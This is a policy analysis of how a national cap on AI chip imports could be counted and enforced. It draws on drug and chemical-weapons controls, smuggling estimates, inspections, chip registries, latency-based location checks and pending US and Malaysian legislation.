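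A plant that makes more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year must declare all of it, to the nearest gram, along with what it used, stored and sent elsewhere. The eCFR's *Deadlines for Submission of Schedule 1 Declarations, Advance Notifications, Reports, and Amendments* sets the deadline at 28 February, about a month before the American declaration is due at the OPCW. A company must also give BIS 200 days' notice before it starts producing at this scale.

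Officials can use these papers to add up what private companies hold, and they can include the government's own stocks, since the one-tonne limit covers the whole state. The importer never has to compare its order with the national total. If a company proposed to import 50 kg when the country held 980 kg, officials would have about six weeks to notice that the import would exceed the limit.

The treaty exempts some small quantities from the count, as BIS did with small chip orders. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare their output. Even 10,000 such laboratories, each making nearly 100 grams, would together produce only about a tonne, whereas thirty buyers placing small chip orders could have exceeded a 2025 country cap.

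According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, relatively few industrial facilities use Schedule 1 chemicals, and hardly any country has a peaceful use for a tonne of them. The one-tonne limit has therefore rarely blocked a sale, so it is weak evidence of how officials would cope if a country reached its compute cap while many legitimate buyers were still waiting.

### What the seller has to know

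A morphine exporter uses the buyer's import certificate, rather than its own calculations, to tell whether an order fits within the national limit. Officials can make arithmetic errors or approve too much, but the certificate comes from the one office that sees every supplier's shipments before they arrive.

| | Narcotic drugs | Schedule 1 chemicals | 2025 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the limit comes from | The importing government's estimate, which the Board confirms | The treaty: one tonne | BIS: 790 million TPP |
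| Who approves or gives notice of a shipment | Both governments approve it | Both governments notify the OPCW | BIS alone approves it |
| Who reports the trade afterwards | Both governments, every quarter | Both governments, every year | No general report from either side |
| What happens at the limit | The Board may notify exporting governments, which must stop | Any further acquisition breaks the treaty | BIS applies a policy of denial |

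BIS's dashboard would have shown exporters the published limit and a total based only on BIS's own licences. If the importing country's government issued import certificates, it would have a second total, and officials could compare the two. If BIS had licensed 650 million TPP for Malaysia and the Malaysian authority had certified 600 million, officials would have to explain the difference of 50 million. Malaysia's trade minister has said the country does not know who is importing the chips, and issuing certificates would give it that information.

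US export control already uses documents like import certificates. For many licensed exports to China, BIS requires a statement about the buyer from China's commerce ministry.

### Would import certificates work for AI chips?

#### Governments that want more chips

Governments tend to be cautious about morphine. Many developing countries use very little, and INCB suggests that some submit estimates below what their patients need. A limit is fairly easy to enforce when a government asks for too little. A government trying to attract data-centre investors would ask for too much compute, and it might certify shipments beyond the cap or leave some out of its records.

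BIS could catch crude cheating by comparing certificates with licences, but deciding how many chips a country needs would be harder. The Board can compare a morphine estimate with the number of patients and with use in similar countries. There is no such standard for computing power, and a company that gets 10,000 chips can usually find uses for 20,000. If governments could raise a chip cap by explaining their needs, as they raise drug limits with supplementary estimates, nearly all of them could give a reason for an increase.

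Certificates would also let the importing government, rather than the US government, decide which local companies got chips when the cap could not cover them all. But the importing government might favour a minister's friends, or a company buying for a Chinese customer, so BIS would still have to vet each buyer.

A government under a cap would still gain from keeping honest records. Under the 2025 rule, chips that failed or left the country were supposed to stop counting toward the cap, so a customs service that could prove this would make room for new ones.

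#### Computing power that leaves without the chips

Under the drug treaty, a drug counts as consumed once a supplier has delivered it for retail sale, medical use or research. Patients must physically have morphine to take it, so the country that imports it is normally the country that uses it.

A data centre in Malaysia can rent all its chips to customers in China from the day it opens. The import certificate would be accurate, and the chips would count towards Malaysia's total, but the certificate would not show who used them. Malaysia could require importers to name their customers, but it would then have to update the list with every new rental contract. Its officials could at least demand to see the contracts, which a foreign chip seller cannot do. They probably would not want to if the data centre's foreign customers paid for the building.

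#### Chips that nobody uses up

Drug limits reset each year because patients use up most of what a country imports. If Kenya receives 20 kg too much morphine, the Board deducts 20 kg from the next year's total, which corrects the error once patients have used the excess.

If a country instead went 40 million TPP (about 2,500 H100s) over a chip cap, BIS could deduct the excess from the next allowance, if there was one, but the chips would keep running for years, and in the meantime the country would have more computing power than the cap allowed. The reporting delays that drug regulators tolerate would therefore do more damage under a chip cap. If a seller shipped 10,000 H100s, a fifth of the 2025 cap, in early January and both governments reported on the drug timetable, the order might not appear in either government's returns until the end of April.

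The import certificate avoids most of this delay because the importing authority adds each order to its total when approving it. Quarterly returns would then be needed only to check the certificates.

#### No board for chips

Drug control needs an international board because many countries export drugs and none can see all the others' sales. The 2025 chip rule dealt with that problem by requiring sellers worldwide to apply to BIS.

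That arrangement is faster than waiting for 214 governments to submit forms, but it means the United States both takes part in the trade and decides whether a country has reached its limit. A government that disputes the Board's decision to recommend a trade stop can take the matter to the UN's Economic and Social Council, but a capped country that thought BIS had counted its chips twice could have complained only to the US government. The capped country would also have had little reason to issue certificates on behalf of a foreign agency that had set its limit without consulting it.

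BIS could reward countries that certified their imports, for example with faster licences or a higher cap. The certificates would become more useful to BIS as Chinese companies sold more AI chips abroad, because BIS receives no licence applications for those sales. A Malaysian import certificate could cover a Huawei chip as easily as an Nvidia one.

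## Checking the count after the chips are delivered

Import certificates and export licences record what officials allowed, but not what happened to the chips afterwards. A server can fail, change owners or be shipped to China a month after it arrives, and dealers can bring in other servers with no paperwork. Officials need information from after delivery to learn how much computing power a country has.

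### How the licence total drifts away from the chips

Suppose BIS has licensed 40,000 H100s for a country under a cap, and several things then happen over two years:

| Event | BIS's licence total | H100s in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers deliver all the licensed chips | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| One local firm sells 2,000 to another under a new licence | 42,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 fail and nobody tells BIS | 42,000 | 39,000 |
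| An owner moves 3,000 abroad and nobody tells BIS | 42,000 | 36,000 |
| Smugglers send 4,000 to China | 42,000 | 32,000 |
| Dealers bring in 9,000 without declaring them | 42,000 | 41,000 |

The final figures nearly match only because the undeclared imports happen to offset the losses. An official who compared them would see little wrong, even though 4,000 chips are in China and BIS has never vetted the owners of another 9,000. BIS has good reason to give no credit for the smuggled chips, but it still needs to know they have gone.

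Customs records sometimes reveal undeclared trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a web page of findings from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI said the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, because two customs offices may classify or value the same goods differently, and many servers contain no AI chips.

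### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers worked from both the supply side and the demand side of the trade.

At the export end, they listed cases of alleged chip diversion from indictments and press investigations. These cases covered about 157,000 chips, equal to some 282,000 H100s. The researchers then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that investigators and journalists had detected roughly a quarter of the trade. This gave an estimate of about 530,000.

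The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely sales of each (about 200 to 12,000 chips a year). Adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling brings the total to about 700,000. The published estimate combines this total with the export-side result and gives more weight to the export side, where indictments supply specific quantities.

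The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and small changes in it alter the result a great deal. Before any allowance for false allegations, the estimate would be about 350,000 H100s at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2.8 million at 10 per cent.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged diversion. In one, US prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia later catalogued equipment equal to only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China.

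Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the stock that sellers reported implied about 100,000 H100s. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the equivalent of 452,000 H100s by the end of 2025. These figures fall within Epoch AI's range, but this is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS number and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting dealers.

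The table converts these quantities into TPP. The Malaysian row assumes $18,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case.

| Chips | In H100s, about | Million TPP | Multiple of the 2025 country cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from Megaspeed's sites | 111,000 | 1,750 | 2.2 |
| Gap in Malaysia–China server trade | 178,000 | 2,810 | 3.6 |
| Smuggled to China, low estimate | 290,000 | 4,580 | 5.8 |
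| Smuggled to China, central estimate | 660,000 | 10,430 | 13 |
| Smuggled to China, high estimate | 1,600,000 | 25,280 | 32 |

The smuggling estimates cover every transit country and date from a time when nobody was enforcing a cap, so they don't predict how many chips would be smuggled under one. They suggest how misleading a licence total could be. Suppose a country had licences for its full 790 million TPP, and chips went missing there at the rate alleged for Megaspeed, about 37 per cent. The country would have only about 500 million TPP left, and BIS would be refusing honest applicants while the missing chips ran in China. Outside estimates can't be used to correct one country's total, because the range for smuggling alone is 26 times the size of the cap.

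### Visits by export control officers

BIS's main tool after delivery is the post-shipment verification. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), specialists pick risky shipments using shipping records, licences and intelligence. An export control officer then visits the buyer to check whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as intended. BIS rates the result favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer could not complete the check, unverified. Staff are supposed to put companies rated unfavourable or unverified on a watch list.

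The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,786 of these visits in fiscal year 2025, plus 54 checks before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Its officers abroad made about 88 per cent of all checks. It had only about a dozen such officers in the mid-2020s, so each made roughly 135 checks a year. These figures cover all kinds of controlled goods, not only chips.

Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for on-site checks, or about one in 14,600. Most exports are ordinary goods that don't need inspection, so the low ratio matters less than how BIS handled the checks it selected. The auditors found 99 of them still open in BIS's tracking system, including 23 that no officer had carried out. BIS managers learned this only from the audit.

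Officers could correct a country's total with a small number of visits if they chose servers at random. Suppose a country has 6,250 servers on record, each with eight H100s, for a total of 50,000 chips. If officers look for 300 of the servers and find six missing, they can estimate that 2 per cent are missing and be fairly confident that the true share is between 0.7 and 4.3 per cent, or 350 to 2,150 chips. That estimate is accurate enough for most decisions under a cap.

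BIS picks risky shipments because it wants to catch violators, so it can't learn much about the average shipment from those visits. Random sampling would require a list of every server and its address. Officers would still miss servers that were not on the list, and an owner could refuse them entry or borrow equipment for the day of the visit.

Sellers also make inspection visits. A broker told reporters that a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of alleged smuggling.

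Visits require staff and the buyer's cooperation, but no new law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requests $239 million for defence-related work in 2026, about twice the 2024 figure, to cover licensing and other enforcement as well as visits. For 2027 the bureau wants 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS budget request FY2027*. At the current rate, they could make about 5,400 more checks a year.

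Insiders may find violations that officers miss. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An informant would receive at least $10 million from a $100 million fine. The bill then went to the House.

### A registry of serial numbers

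A chip registry lists each chip by a unique number, with its owner, location and condition. A country's total is the sum of the TPP of the working chips listed as located there. In the example at the start, the sale between two local firms would change the owner on 2,000 entries and leave the total at 40,000.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that Nvidia already fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory, which lets the chip prove its identity. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, judges that a chip registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Few factories can make advanced chips, so officials could record each chip's identification number at a small number of sites. The lasting burden would fall on owners, who would have to record every sale, move and failure for years.

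A registry misses chips made before it started, unless their owners declare them. It also misses Chinese chips unless their makers take part. Some entries may be false, because a smuggler won't update a chip's address. No US rule currently requires a registry, and BIS's new monthly reports don't include serial numbers.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. To check a country's cap, BIS also needs to know which country the chips are in. It could know that Microsoft owns a million chips without knowing how many of them are in Malaysia.

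### Timing a chip's reply

Officials could test some of the addresses from a distance. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = delay × speed of light ÷ 2

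If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km from the server. That means it is not in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because a nearby chip may be on a congested network. If a chip doesn't reply at all, it may have failed, its owner may have unplugged it, or someone may have moved it to another country, such as China.

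The method has a further weakness for a country cap, which requires officials to determine which country a chip is in. The data centres of Johor, in southern Malaysia, are a few dozen kilometres from Singapore. That distance adds about 0.3 milliseconds to a reply, less than the ordinary variation in network delays. An owner could move 5,000 chips from Malaysia to Singapore, and the timing test might not detect the move.

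Smugglers could also extract the key and copy it to an ordinary computer, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that computer were in Johor, it would answer on time while the chip worked in China.

Ansari cites an estimate that the method's network of several dozen landmark servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install, starting with its Blackwell chips. Honest owners might install it to find lost equipment, but smugglers can choose not to.

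#### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips. Chips would need it before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, according to the bill text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if someone diverted or tampered with their products, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*.

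The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November it was part of the Senate's annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century. If the president signed the defence bill in late December, the location requirement would be due by late June 2027.

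The Act would help more with new chips than old ones. Under the 2025 text, a chip already installed in Malaysia would need location verification only when somebody moved or sold it. As introduced, the bill also allowed, but did not require, the Commerce Secretary to record each exported chip's location and current user. Those records would effectively form a registry, which BIS could use to count chips by country.

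### Malaysia's disclosure plan

A host government can inspect a data centre without another country's permission. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law to monitor data centres and their chips. Operators would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Johari said that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. A licence total would still include those chips after they left Malaysia.

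The plan covers less than a cap would need. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), operators would declare only GPUs under US export controls, so Huawei's chips would not be counted. Some operators only rent out space and power, and may know little about what their tenants do. The Digital Ministry expects to present its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Malaysia already controls the movement of American AI chips out of the country, but this does not give officials a count of the chips still there.

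Electricity use is a rough check on the declarations. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling draws about 1 kilowatt, so a data centre that draws 50 megawatts could hold 50,000 H100s, or 790 million TPP. If it holds GB300s instead, at an assumed 2 kilowatts each, it could have 25,000 chips, or about 1,500 million TPP. The same meter reading is therefore consistent with computing power equal to one country cap or nearly two.

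Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls it "virtually impossible" to count accelerators from power use alone. It adds that the minister had not said whether operators must give models and serial numbers, or whether officials would carry out inspections.

Electricity readings are more useful for flagging suspicious declarations than for counting chips. If an operator declares 2,000 H100s but draws 10 megawatts, officials should ask what else is running. If it declares 10,000 but draws 1 megawatt, the chips may be idle or gone, and someone has to visit the site to find out which.

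### What researchers propose for international agreements

Researchers who design treaties on advanced AI also need to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight treaty proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and six would track chips from production.

New chips are the easiest to track because few firms make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use.

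Hidden chips are much harder to count. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a single site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owners actively hide it. Missing such a site would make the count wrong by 20% to 200% of a country's allowance under the 2025 cap.

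Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras so that nobody could remove them without being seen. This needs no new technology, but governments must let the inspectors in.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would give countries a reason to accept inspectors, because any country that refused them would lose its supply of advanced chips. Officials would first give the chips unique numbers and enter them in a registry, then add random audits and a record of each chip's successive holders. Only countries whose AI regulation an international agency had certified could import the chips.

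Together, these measures would give BIS most of the total it needs. They were designed for treaties, which are harder to check than a cap because inspectors must also find out what the chips are computing. Ansari cites an estimate that the on-chip controls for this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Officials enforcing a cap could do without these controls because they only need to count capacity.

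Getting governments to consent is the larger obstacle. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not disputes over sovereignty. The proposals mostly assume that governments have signed an agreement, but the countries capped in 2025 had signed none.

### Who bears the cost of an excess

Suppose inspectors find 900 million TPP in a country with a cap of 790 million. The excess of 110 million is about 7,000 H100s.

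An exporter that held valid licences and told BIS the truth has broken no rule, even if its order took the country over the cap, because BIS made the count and issued the licences. An exporter that lied, or knew its customer would divert the chips, can face civil or criminal penalties. BIS reported about $324 million in such penalties for 2025, and the Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years in prison.

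A buyer with properly licensed chips can keep them, because the 2025 cap provision gave BIS no power to make an owner give them up. If chips were exported in violation of the rules, US law forbids anyone who knows this to buy, sell or service them.

Most of the burden therefore falls on the next applicants. If BIS raised the country's cap to 1,000 million TPP for the following period and counted what was already installed, new buyers, who may have had nothing to do with the excess, would have 100 million to share instead of 210 million. A lower allowance does give the host government a reason to police undeclared imports, but it is a poor penalty when BIS made the mistake. BIS could deduct only the chips that came in without a licence, and not any excess caused by its own errors. It could also refuse further licences to the companies that brought in the unlicensed chips before reducing anyone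 else's share.
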